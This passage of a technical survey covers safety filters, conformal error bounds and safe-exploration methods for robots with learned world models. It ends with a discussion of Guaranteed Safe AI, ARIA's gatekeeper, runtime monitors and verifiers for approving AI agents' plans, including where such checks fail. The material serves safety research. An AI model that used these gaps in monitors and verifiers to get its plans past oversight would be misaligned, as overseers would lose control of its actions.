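Another filter in the test, ACoFi, compares the value function's estimate with an updated estimate one step later. Its score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone. Both estimates depended on what the value function had learned from the same wrong model, so they could match even when both were inaccurate.

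Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, found the same effect with a different world model, in a simulation where a pusher moves a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery partway through a run, the block slid on instead of stopping. The error in its predicted position rose to 2.79 times normal, while the disagreement among three models fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in 2% of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect the physics, raised the disagreement more than any change in friction did.

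Khan and Šiljak traced this to the evidence the models use. The models receive the pusher's velocity as an input, and their predictions largely don't depend on how the block responded to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction would show. Because this is true of all the models, there is no reason to expect their predictions to differ when friction changes, so adding more varied models to the ensemble would probably not help.

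In familiar conditions, disagreement is still informative one step ahead, where its rank correlation with the physical error was 0.56. The correlation fell to almost zero over a long imagined run, which is what a planner relies on. *Biased Dreams* (2026) suggests that such a decline can occur because long predictions drift towards familiar latents, where the models agree, even as the predictions depart from what would really happen. The correlation also depends on how the actions are chosen. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and later prediction error when the actions came from a policy for the task, and 0.027 when they were random.

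### Planning for the measured error

On Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, the gap between the predicted latent and the next observed one did react, rising to 2.08 times its normal size. Cao and Bansal base their filter on this gap. At each step, the filter:

1. encodes the new images and measures how far the resulting latent is from the predicted one,
2. updates an error radius by adaptive conformal inference, which widens it after a miss,
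3. predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to,
4. searches all latents within the radius for the one with the lowest value, and
5. carries out the fallback action if that lowest value is too low.

The measured error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

The search allows for an error in the next latent, but the value function still uses the old dynamics for every later step. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, as in Nakamura and colleagues' test. It must start turning 0.8 m from the wall. If the car actually moves at 1.5 m/s, it must start 0.4 m sooner, at 1.2 m. But with a step of 0.05 s, a model that still predicts 1 m/s is off by only 2.5 cm per step. If the latent were simply the car's position,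 a search radius of 2.5 cm would trigger the turn far too late. The radius used in Cao and Bansal's experiment was large enough, but the method provides no way to calculate how large it needs to be.

In their second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With the world model as trained, their filter had the fewest failures of the methods they compared and a similar success rate. When they made the model less accurate by changing the length of its time step or feeding it old images, their filter had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures but often treated the situation as unfamiliar and stalled.

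Cao and Bansal tested four filters, including their own, on a real arm throwing a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 120 recorded throws, half successes and half failures, with each filter, for 480 runs in total. In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the throws that would have missed. When the arm's recorded motion jerked the tomato out suddenly, their filter and UNISafe still rescued many, but the other two largely failed to. When the images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the best competing filter rescued half as many throws as theirs. Because these were replays, the planner couldn't respond to the filter's interventions, so the test could not show the stalling seen in simulation.

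Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees". Like the model monitor described earlier, it detects an error only after taking a step that reveals it. They prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the error radius, but the bound is weak at the settings used for the real arm. With a probability of at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. The bound also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may be false if the filter performs recovery manoeuvres that those runs don't contain.

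### SLS²: tubes around latents

Nath and colleagues instead apply robust MPC directly to the latents. Their method, SLS², plans a path through the latent space, surrounds it with a tube, and uses disturbance feedback to keep the real latents inside the tube.

This requires small latents. For their robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues represented each camera image with 98,304 numbers. For a rope held by two arms, Nath and colleagues' encoder reduces each image to 12 numbers. The planner adds the change in each number since the previous image, so the state has 24 numbers.

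Conformal prediction provides three margins. The first bounds the error of the latent dynamics and determines the width of the tube. The second sets how high the safety classifier's score must be before the planner accepts a latent as safe. The third defines the region of familiar latents, which must contain the whole tube.

By the theorem, the real latents stay in the tube for the length of one plan with probability at least 1 − *δ*. This assumes that the errors are exchangeable and that the feedback is correct for the actual dynamics, although the planner computes the feedback from a linear approximation.

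Nath and colleagues tested SLS² in simulation on about 35 starts and goals per task. The table gives the share of runs that broke no constraint. The last column gives results for their own version of Nakamura and colleagues' filter.

| Task | SLS² | Same planner without tubes | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an arm's joint out of a range of angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move a cube with the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
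| Carry a rope over an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The tubes clearly helped with the cube and the rope. On the rope task, SLS² reached the goal in 89% of runs, slightly fewer than the planner without tubes. But 35 safe runs rule out only violation rates above about 8%, with 95% confidence, and the theorem adds little assurance for the rope. Nath and colleagues calibrated the rope's error bound with a miss rate of 40%, so the theorem's guarantee is at best a 60% chance of staying in the tube during one plan.

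Computing a plan took 0.36 s for the arm and the cube and 0.65 s for the rope. A simulation can be paused for that long, but the rope and cube data have 20 steps per second, which would leave a real robot 0.05 s per step. Nath and colleagues did have two real arms stretch a rope, but they used the planner without the tubes or safety constraints, so that test did not evaluate the certified version. The limitation they discuss themselves is that the planner performs poorly on tasks with a long sequence of manoeuvres, such as pushing a T-shaped block into place, because it measures progress by straight-line distance between latents.

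#### Is there a terminal safe set?

SLS² does not require a fallback. The planner must follow the learned dynamics, respect the control limits, and keep the tube inside the familiar region and on the safe side of the classifier. The same constraints apply at every step of the plan, including the last. The last latent differs only in having a terminal cost, which penalizes its distance from a reference path but doesn't rule out any endpoint.

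Without a terminal set, the shifting argument has no state to append, so an acceptable plan now doesn't imply one at the next step. The plans also cover only ten steps (half a second) for the cube and the rope, and five steps (a tenth of a second) for the arm. A plan can therefore end in a latent that the classifier accepts but from which failure is unavoidable. This is why the car whose planner looked one second ahead drove into the obstacle, even with a perfect model. SLS² therefore certifies that the system will probably stay within its limits for up to half a second, but it doesn't certify a fallback as defined here.

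A terminal set would be hard to add because some controller would have to keep the latents inside it indefinitely, while a conformal error bound allows a small chance of a miss at every step. If the limit is 10% over ten steps, or 1% per step, the union bound on the chance of a miss reaches 100% after 100 steps, or five seconds. A set that is safe for a stated time would be more realistic.

Another option is to require plans to end where a learned value function is positive. Unlike the tube, the value function accounts for what happens after the plan ends, but it has no error bound. In Nath and colleagues' cube test, the filter that relied on a learned value function broke the height limit in every run.

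### What the encoder discards

All of these methods act on latents, so they can use only the information that the encoder keeps. An encoder trained to make the next latent easy to predict may discard information that matters for safety.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a ball that a planner pushes through a simulated maze. In each run, a block somewhere in the maze is visible in the camera images but does not affect the ball's measured position and speed. Before each action, the filter decides whether the ball would touch a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while braking afterwards. If so, the action is a hazard and the ball should brake immediately.

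They compared a filter on the planner's own latent, one on a latent trained to predict the safety labels as well, and one with a separate encoder trained only on those labels. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept 2% of hazards:

| Latent that the filter uses | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
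| The planner's, trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| From a separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

All three filters meet the 2% target within sampling error, but the first accepts 15.3% of the hazards that the block causes. The target is an average over all hazards, and walls cause most of them. If one hazard in ten involved the block, a filter could accept 15.3% of those and 0.5% of the others and still accept 2% overall. An engineer could not tell from the overall rate that the filter does much worse on hazards involving the block.

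To confirm that the filter on the planner's latent did not respond to the block's position, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was hazardous in one and safe in the other. That filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs.

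With the separate encoder, the planner also reached as many goals as it did with no filter. But 6% of runs with the separate encoder ended against a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two filters.

#### Why a later check cannot help

A filter on latents computes its decision from the latent and the proposed action. If two scenes have the same latent and the planner proposes the same action in both, the filter's decision is the same. When that action is safe in one scene and hazardous in the other, the decision is wrong in one of them.

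This holds whatever the filter computes, because a better classifier, a value function, an ensemble and a search over nearby latents all start from the same numbers. More calibration data can change only which of the two errors the filter makes. The argument doesn't apply to the separate encoder, which uses the images directly. But that encoder can't recover anything the images don't show, such as the temperature of a pan, for which the robot would need another sensor.

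Watching the latents over time doesn't always help either. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system in which the latent model is exact while the real system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. In a discrete-time version, the latent is the arm's position, and a hidden quantity *y* grows by 10% per step without affecting the arm. The system is safe while *y* is below 1. In one run *y* starts at 0 and stays there, and in another it starts at 0.01 and passes 1 after 49 steps. The latents and controls are identical in both runs, so no monitor that uses only these can tell the runs apart. The measured prediction error, which Cao and Bansal rely on, is zero throughout.

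The failure occurs only when the latents show no trace of *y*, *y* grows by itself, and safety keeps getting worse as *y* grows. If *y* affected the arm's motion, a monitor could in principle infer it from that motion. If *y* shrank by itself, the engineer could allow for it with a margin. For example, with *y*⁺ = 0.5*y* + *w* and |*w*| ≤ 0.1, once *y* is below 0.2 it stays below 0.2, like the lane car's error.

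Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian prove a general bound for the favourable case. A certificate on the latents carries over to the real system if it includes two margins. One grows with the error of the latent dynamics. The other, which they call the fibre defect, is the largest difference in real safety between a reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent. In the example with the shrinking *y*, the fibre defect is at most 0.4, or 0.2 if the reference state has *y* = 0.

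For learned encoders of a cart that balances a pole, the fibre defect showed which encoders gave a useful bound, but the size of the model error did not. An engineer who chooses an encoder for its accurate predictions may therefore pick one that can't support a certificate.

#### Measuring the loss from recordings

Computing the fibre defect requires the true state, which a robot that sees only images doesn't have. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian replace the defect with a quantity called the overlap, which needs only recorded actions labelled safe or hazardous. They sort the recordings into cells of similar latents and actions. The overlap is the share of safe recordings whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

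Suppose one cell holds 60 safe recordings and one hazard, and another holds 40 safe recordings and no hazards. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject the hazard only by also rejecting the 60 safe actions in the same cell, so the overlap is 60% (60 of the 100 safe recordings).

In the maze, the overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent, 94–96% after training with safety labels, and 44–46% for the separate encoder. These figures depend on how finely the engineer divides the latents. With twice as many groups, the separate encoder's overlap fell to 37%. A trained filter can also distinguish cases within a group, which is why the filters refused far fewer safe actions than expected from the overlap. The measure is therefore better for comparing encoders than for predicting how a filter will perform.

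The evidence comes from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, so the 2% limit isn't guaranteed to hold for actions a planner chooses. The overlap can reveal a missing block only if the recordings include hazards that the block caused. If nobody had placed a block in the maze, the planner's latent could have had a low overlap and still failed to represent blocks.

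## Certifying with fewer assumptions about the world

Each certificate so far depends on an assumption that data alone cannot confirm, such as an error bound, a smoothness constant or exchangeability. A short argument shows that without such assumptions, an engineer cannot certify a fallback from the robot's own experience.

### Two worlds with the same record

A delivery robot has used every door on its floor except one. In world A, that door opens from both sides. In world B, it locks behind the robot, and the room beyond has no other exit. The robot's observations so far are the same in both worlds.

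Suppose a rule uses only this record to decide whether to certify that the robot will have a way back. The record is the same in both worlds, so the decision is too. Certifying the door is wrong in world B, and refusing to certify it is wrong in world A. A rule that decides at random, certifying the door with probability *p*, is wrong with probability *p* in world B and 1 − *p* in world A, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The robot could find out which world it is in only by going through the door, and in world B it couldn't get back.

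Refusing is at least harmless if the robot knows that it can safely stay where it is. In an example from *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), however, the agent has no action that it knows is safe. In one world, the first of two actions earns a reward at every step, and the second leads to a state that earns nothing forever. In the other world the actions are swapped, and the agent starts without knowing which world it is in.

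A certificate for an untried action must therefore exclude some worlds by assumption. Even a specification meant to hold in all possible worlds covers only the worlds someone has counted as possible. There are three natural objections.

The first assumption is that the model's errors are bounded. If the model predicts that the door will open from inside, and the error bound covers this door, then world B is impossible. This conclusion depends on the bound, because the record alone doesn't exclude world B. Naveed and colleagues' drone relies on such bounds whenever it tries a new manoeuvre.

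The second is that the new action resembles old ones. The robot may have used 99 similar doors, all of which opened from both sides. This is evidence about the hundredth door only if doors that look alike behave alike, and a fire escape door that opens from only one side can look like any other from the corridor.

The third is that a probability would be enough. If all 100 doors are exchangeable, the chance that the first 99 open from both sides and the last one locks is at most 1%. But exchangeability rules out any world in which the last door is untried for a reason, such as the staff keeping it shut because it is the one that locks.

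### Why a good average is not enough

Much of learning theory avoids the problem by letting the agent make mistakes and judging it over the long run. The usual measure is regret, the reward a good policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. An algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step tends to zero. This goal is sensible if the agent can recover from every mistake, but an agent that enters a trap early loses reward at every later step.

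Some definitions of regret leave out this loss because they compare the agent only with the best policy from its present position. A robot locked in a room then scores perfectly, because nobody could do better from inside. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour, in this sense, in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that, unless the agent can earn almost the maximum reward forever, every event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself.

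A falling error rate may not be enough either. Suppose the chance of a fatal error at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1). Over the first 999 steps it averages 0.65%, and the average tends to zero as the run continues. But the chance of surviving all 999 steps is ½ × ⅔ × … × 999/1000, or 1 in 1,000. If the chance of a fatal error at each step were 1/(*t* + 1)² instead, half of all robots would survive indefinitely.

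When a single failure can't be undone, the total risk over a run matters, but adaptive conformal inference and the controller of Shi and Jones limit only the average rate of violations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the total extra risk over a run to shrink towards zero as the planned run gets longer. Its algorithm achieves this by asking for help.

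### What to assume instead

Researchers have proposed several ways to explore without a full, trusted model. Each excludes different worlds:

| Approach | What the certificate relies on | Worlds it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | A limit on how fast safety changes from place to place | Those with a sudden drop |
| Belief over models | A probability for each possible model | Those that the belief gives little or no weight |
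| Rehearsed returns | Practice at getting back | Those where the next return differs from the practice |
| Visited states | A record of what has worked | Those that change or wear out |
| Mentor | Someone who knows what is safe | Those where the mentor is wrong or too slow |
| Local facts | A measurement here and a limit on how fast the dynamics change | Those where the dynamics change abruptly |

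### Smoothness

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) gives each state a safety value that must stay above a threshold. The robot can measure this value only at the states it visits. If the value changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, a robot that measures a value at least *m* above the threshold can certify every state within a distance of *m*/*L*.

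A margin of 0.6 certifies a radius of 0.3 if *L* is 2, but only 0.1 if *L* is 6. If the engineer assumes *L* is 2 and it is actually 6, a state at the edge of the certified radius could be 1.2 below the threshold.

Each new measurement can extend the certified region. If *L* = 2 and the robot measures a margin of 0.5 after moving 0.3 from its starting point, it can go another 0.25. Its steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, and it stops before reaching the boundary.

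A state can satisfy the safety limit and still be a trap. For example, a crater floor may be flat enough for a rover to drive on, but the rover may not be able to climb back out. The algorithm, SafeMDP, therefore enters a new state only if it can also return to the previously certified region through states that satisfy the safety limit, a property known as returnability. With a stated probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything that it could safely reach and return from, to within a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that a set of starting states is known to be safe and that the robot knows where each action leads.

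Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars with a crater in one corner. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without entering the crater. A version that ignored returnability soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target, and a version that ignored the safety limit drove over the crater's edge.

The test is good evidence for checking the way back, but it didn't use the certified method. It took the safe set directly from a Gaussian process, without *L*, and the confidence band extended only about 1.4 standard deviations on either side. This band was narrower than the fixed one that proved unsafe in the SafeOpt tests.

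Two 2025 successors relax the requirement to know where actions lead. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* requires every exploratory plan to respect the constraints and end in the safe set under all dynamics still considered possible. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* covers systems that behave randomly. Its method learns the probability that a run stays safe and the probability that it ends where the system can be reset, and tries only controls for which both are high enough. The method still needs an initial set of safe controls and an assumption about how regular the dynamics are.

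This kind of caution can also rule out safe behaviour permanently. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* acknowledges that its method cannot discover safe behaviour if getting there means first trying something that might be unsafe. For example, the robot will never use a second safe region if the only route to it crosses uncertified ground.

### A belief over models

An engineer can also give each possible model a probability and require the robot to have a good chance of getting home. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an exploration policy safe at level *δ* if a robot recalled at a random moment would get home with probability at least *δ*.

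Averaging the models and checking for a way home in the result can greatly overestimate the robot's chance of getting back. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the handle inside the room works and that it doesn't. In the average model, each push on the handle has an independent 50% chance of opening the door, so the robot gets out within ten pushes with probability 99.9%. In reality, if the first push fails, all later ones will fail too, so its chance of getting out is only 50%.

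Checking that every possible model contains a way home isn't enough either, because the robot may not know which way to take. Moldovan and Abbeel describe two equally likely worlds in which the way back lies through different states.

Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan in the average model but subtract a penalty for each uncertain step. In the door example, a push adds a 50% chance of getting home and incurs a penalty of 0.5, so the guaranteed chance of return is zero, although the true chance is 50%. The approximation is conservative, sometimes by a wide margin.

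The result depends on the initial belief. If the designer starts with 99% confidence in the handle instead of 50%, a robot that must have a 95% chance of getting home may enter the room, even though nobody has learned anything about the door. The belief also has to specify which unknowns are related, because a robot can learn about a place it hasn't visited only from related places. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) applies the same idea to learned models. The agent keeps a conservative set of policies that are probably safe, improves its policy only within that set, and tries to enlarge the set as it learns.

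### Rehearsed returns

A robot can also practise returning to its starting point. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one policy to do this and another to do the task. The return policy comes with an estimate of how likely it is to succeed after any given action. If the estimate for a proposed action is too low, the return policy takes over before the robot takes that action. The robot can go further as its return policy improves.

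In simulation, a robot arm that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as with ordinary training and eventually performed equally well. For a running robot that could fall off a cliff, manual resets fell to about a tenth of the number with ordinary training. In a small grid world, requiring an estimated 40% chance of return cut manual resets by 78% without slowing the robot down.

The estimate is learned, so it isn't a certificate. Eysenbach and colleagues state that the robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. The method reduces the number of falls but needs some to learn from. That is acceptable in a simulator, but not if the first fall destroys the robot.

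Even a return that has always worked can stop working. Suppose a robot has driven down a ramp and back up 50 times with a full battery. If the trips are independent and conditions stay the same, 50 successes rule out failure rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence. But suppose that on the next trip the battery is at 20% and the climb needs 25%. The earlier trips provide no evidence about this case. Rain on the ramp, a heavier load or a van parked across the top could also prevent the robot from returning.

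The robot's own actions can also remove the way back. For example, a plank may bear five crossings and break on the sixth. Returning to the starting position also does not restore everything else the robot changed. If it breaks a glass and drives back to its charger, the glass is still broken. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a real robot would have to judge from noisy sensors whether it had restored the starting state. If the sensors can't detect what has changed, the return will count as a success.

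### Staying among visited states

The most cautious policy would be to repeat only what has already worked. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider a version in which the agent takes only actions it has seen a mentor take in the same state. They think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment, the agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so the rule almost never allows it to act.

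If the agent treats similar states as the same, it is relying on smoothness again. The rule also assumes that the world doesn't change. A robot that safely crossed a frozen pond every day in January could fall through the ice in March.

A visited state may not be safe in itself, even if the world stays the same. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one is safe at a level of 80% and the other is certain to end in a trap. A list of safe states and actions can't capture this difference, because safety depends on how often the robot uses each action and what it does next.

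### Asking a mentor

If a mentor knows which actions are safe, the agent can ask the mentor instead of experimenting. Cohen and Hutter's agent assigns probabilities to a large set of world models. At each step it keeps the most probable models until their combined probability reaches *β*, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. It lets the mentor decide if no policy has positive value in the worst case, or if it estimates that the mentor might do much better.

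The safety proof uses the two-worlds argument. Take any event that has never happened, such as the robot locking itself in. The true world has a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and then gives no reward ever again. No observation made before the event can distinguish the two. If *β* is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers, so the agent avoids causing the event or lets the mentor decide. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, as long as it is simple enough for the agent's models to represent. The chance that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

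> (1 − *β*)/(*cw*)

where *w* is the initial probability of the true world and *c* is the twin's initial probability divided by *w*. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 10%, keeping this chance below 1% requires *β* to be at least 99.999%. A designer who doesn't know which world is true can't calculate *w*, though a period in which the mentor makes all the decisions should increase it. If the set of models does not contain the true world, the guarantee disappears. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that the agent is computable in practice only for very simple sets of models.

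Kosoy's algorithm works with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser. It acts on its own only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis that remains plausible. This is safe if the adviser never enters a trap and the algorithm has not discarded the true hypothesis.

Plaut and colleagues extend mentor-based guarantees to environments with infinitely many states. Their agent asks for help whenever the mentor has not demonstrated the proposed action in a state close enough to the current one. They prove that the agent's average performance approaches the mentor's and that it asks for help less and less often.

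However, the number of requests grows with the length *T* of the run, roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of quantities that describe the state. Ignoring constant factors, a run of a million steps requires about 32,000 requests with one quantity and 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with existing data could reduce the number of requests considerably.

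Their proof also assumes a form of smoothness, meaning that an action the mentor approved in one state must be nearly as safe in similar states. In their example of spots on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would have to count as dissimilar. The agent therefore needs a reliable way to recognize unfamiliar states, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem. The latent filter that failed on stiffer bags of sweets may have lacked this ability.

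In all three methods the mentor responds before anything else happens, which Waymo's cars could not count on during the power cut.

### Fallbacks from a few local facts

Past data may not be reliable for a system that has just been damaged, because its dynamics have changed. Ornik (2019), in *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, asks which states are guaranteed to be reachable given only the system's response to controls at its present state and a limit on how quickly that response can vary elsewhere. One of the examples is an aircraft in distress. *Reachability of Nonlinear Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2021) explains that brief test inputs can reveal the local response, and that the limit can come from the system's design and the laws of physics.

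Suppose a damaged drone finds that it can fly at up to 1 m/s in either direction along a street. If its available speed falls by at most 0.1 m/s for every metre it travels, it can still fly at 1 − 0.1*d* m/s or faster after *d* metres. In 10 s it can therefore cover at least 10(1 − 1/*e*) ≈ 6.3 m, whatever the rest of the dynamics look like, which is enough to reach a landing spot 6 m away. If the speed could fall by 0.2 m/s per metre, the guaranteed distance would be only 4.3 m, and the drone could not certify that spot.

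The drone doesn't need a model of its new dynamics, but it still needs a correct bound on how fast they change. If a second rotor fails after 3 m, the drone's response changes abruptly and the calculation no longer applies.

Proving that a system can reach a state is also not enough to certify a fallback. *Guaranteed Reachability on Riemannian Manifolds for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2024) defines the guaranteed set as the states that every system consistent with the known facts could reach. Different systems may need different controls to reach the same state, so a state can be in the set even if no single control works for every system. In the street, the drone can solve this problem by measuring its position and steering towards the landing spot. A more complicated system might have to repeat its test inputs along the way to discover which controls work. The definition also doesn't require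 the route to avoid obstacles, so an engineer would have to add that constraint, and make sure that the system can stay at its destination, before calling the result a certificate.

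## Approving AI plans in the open world

An AI agent that runs a company's servers or buys its supplies acts in an open world, where nobody can list in advance all the objects, actors and effects that matter to a plan. A robot deciding whether to use a door can at least identify the door. Whoever approves the AI agent's plans needs the same certificate, a proof that a fallback exists in every world in a set *W*, but they don't know which quantities make up a world.

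Widening a world model's error bound doesn't account for effects that the model can't represent. If a model of a database consists of tables and rows, an error bound can limit how many rows a faulty command might damage. But no bound on rows covers an email that the company's software sends whenever a row changes, because the model doesn't represent emails.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, distinguish closed tasks from open ones by who supplies the check. In a closed task such as chess, the rules already define success, while in an open task the agent has to work out part of the check before it acts. In their example, an agent asked to rebook a trip because a supplier has moved a meeting may find the right flight but have no authority to buy it. They would let it place a hold on a domestic fare below a price cap and release the hold if nobody approves the purchase.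 The hold preserves a fallback that buying a non-refundable ticket would remove.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI is a family of proposals that require a proof before an AI system's output can affect the world. It draws partly on Eric Drexler's open agency model, which divides an AI system into parts that specify a task, solve it and check the solution. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, developed a related proposal called the open agency architecture. In it, a powerful AI works inside a sealed computer, and a plan may leave only with a proof that it meets a specification. If the AI finds no proof, nothing leaves. But a plan with a valid proof can leave even if the world model behind the proof is wrong.

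*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general way to approve an AI system's output. A world model predicts what the output will do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the output against both. The verifier may prove that no violation can occur or put an upper limit on the probability of one. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and overestimate those effects where it can't predict them exactly.

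They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it:

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A chatbot approved after testing |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | The latent dynamics of a robot's safety filter |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people have written | AI-written models of an epidemic, compared with published ones |
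| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same epidemic models after a complete audit |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics | A circuit model derived from physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that a program always sorts its input |

Level 5 suits claims about what a program outputs, but a fallback depends on what happens after the output. The two-worlds argument rules out certifying an untried action for every possible world. One system can use different levels for different parts, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a less rigorous one of the people around it.

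Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic instead, as a robust controller treats wind. The model lists a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and the verifier checks the plan against each of them.

The proposal also includes a runtime monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong. Switching off a moving car's controller would be dangerous, so a trustworthy backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state. In the driving example, the backup has fewer safety requirements and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings.

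Those weaker assumptions also constrain the main controller, because the car has to stay within the backup's limits before anything goes wrong. If the main controller relies on dry-road braking and the monitor then detects ice, the car may already be going too fast for the backup to stop it, even though the backup's assumptions are correct.

### The backup policy in ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI-assisted process that would let another AI act only within verified limits. If verification of the high-performance policy failed, the system would switch to a backup policy that would perform the task less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

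Dalrymple also set requirements for the first applications. Scientists should already broadly understand the problem and be able to measure it in enough detail, and small differences in starting conditions should not make it unpredictable. The candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. These systems are large and complicated, but the requirements exclude many of the cases that make the open world difficult.

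In late 2025, ARIA stopped the selection process for the machine-learning part of the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that many of the required capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon without a dedicated team. ARIA moved the £18 million earmarked for that work to tools for modelling and verification.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme then dropped a planned funding call for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity its first focus. The programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Existing application projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as programme director.

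In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. A certified combination of main controller, monitor and backup controller remains one possible application, but the programme has moved first to software, where the proof is about a program that a verifier can read in full. The programme therefore may not show whether a backup policy can be certified for a system as large as a power grid.

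### Can anyone write the model?

The main objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that nobody can write a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would also need accurate data on the starting conditions. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software guarantees covered the program but not the landing.

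Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says of proofs relative to a world model in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Another objection in the talk is that neural networks are far too large for existing verification tools. This matters less for approving plans, because a verifier can check a proposed plan without analysing the network that produced it. The objection about reality applies to verifying both networks and plans.

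#### "Uncertainty can be modelled"

Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model can state that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Researchers in formal verification call such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't.

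This works well when a physical or legal limit sets the bound. A planner can allow for everywhere a pedestrian might walk in two seconds because people can't walk very fast. It is harder to see what limits a person's response to a message. A commenter on the same post asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

Suppose an agent wants to email a bank clerk. If the model allows for every possible response, it includes one where the clerk misreads the email and empties the account, so the verifier rejects every email. If the modeller leaves that response out as too unlikely, the model is no longer sound. Another commenter on Ammann's post calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible.

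Limiting what the clerk can do sometimes avoids this problem. If the bank's systems block transfers above £200 without a second signature, the approver can certify a maximum loss from one transfer without modelling anyone's mind. The certificate depends on the bank enforcing its limit, which someone can test.

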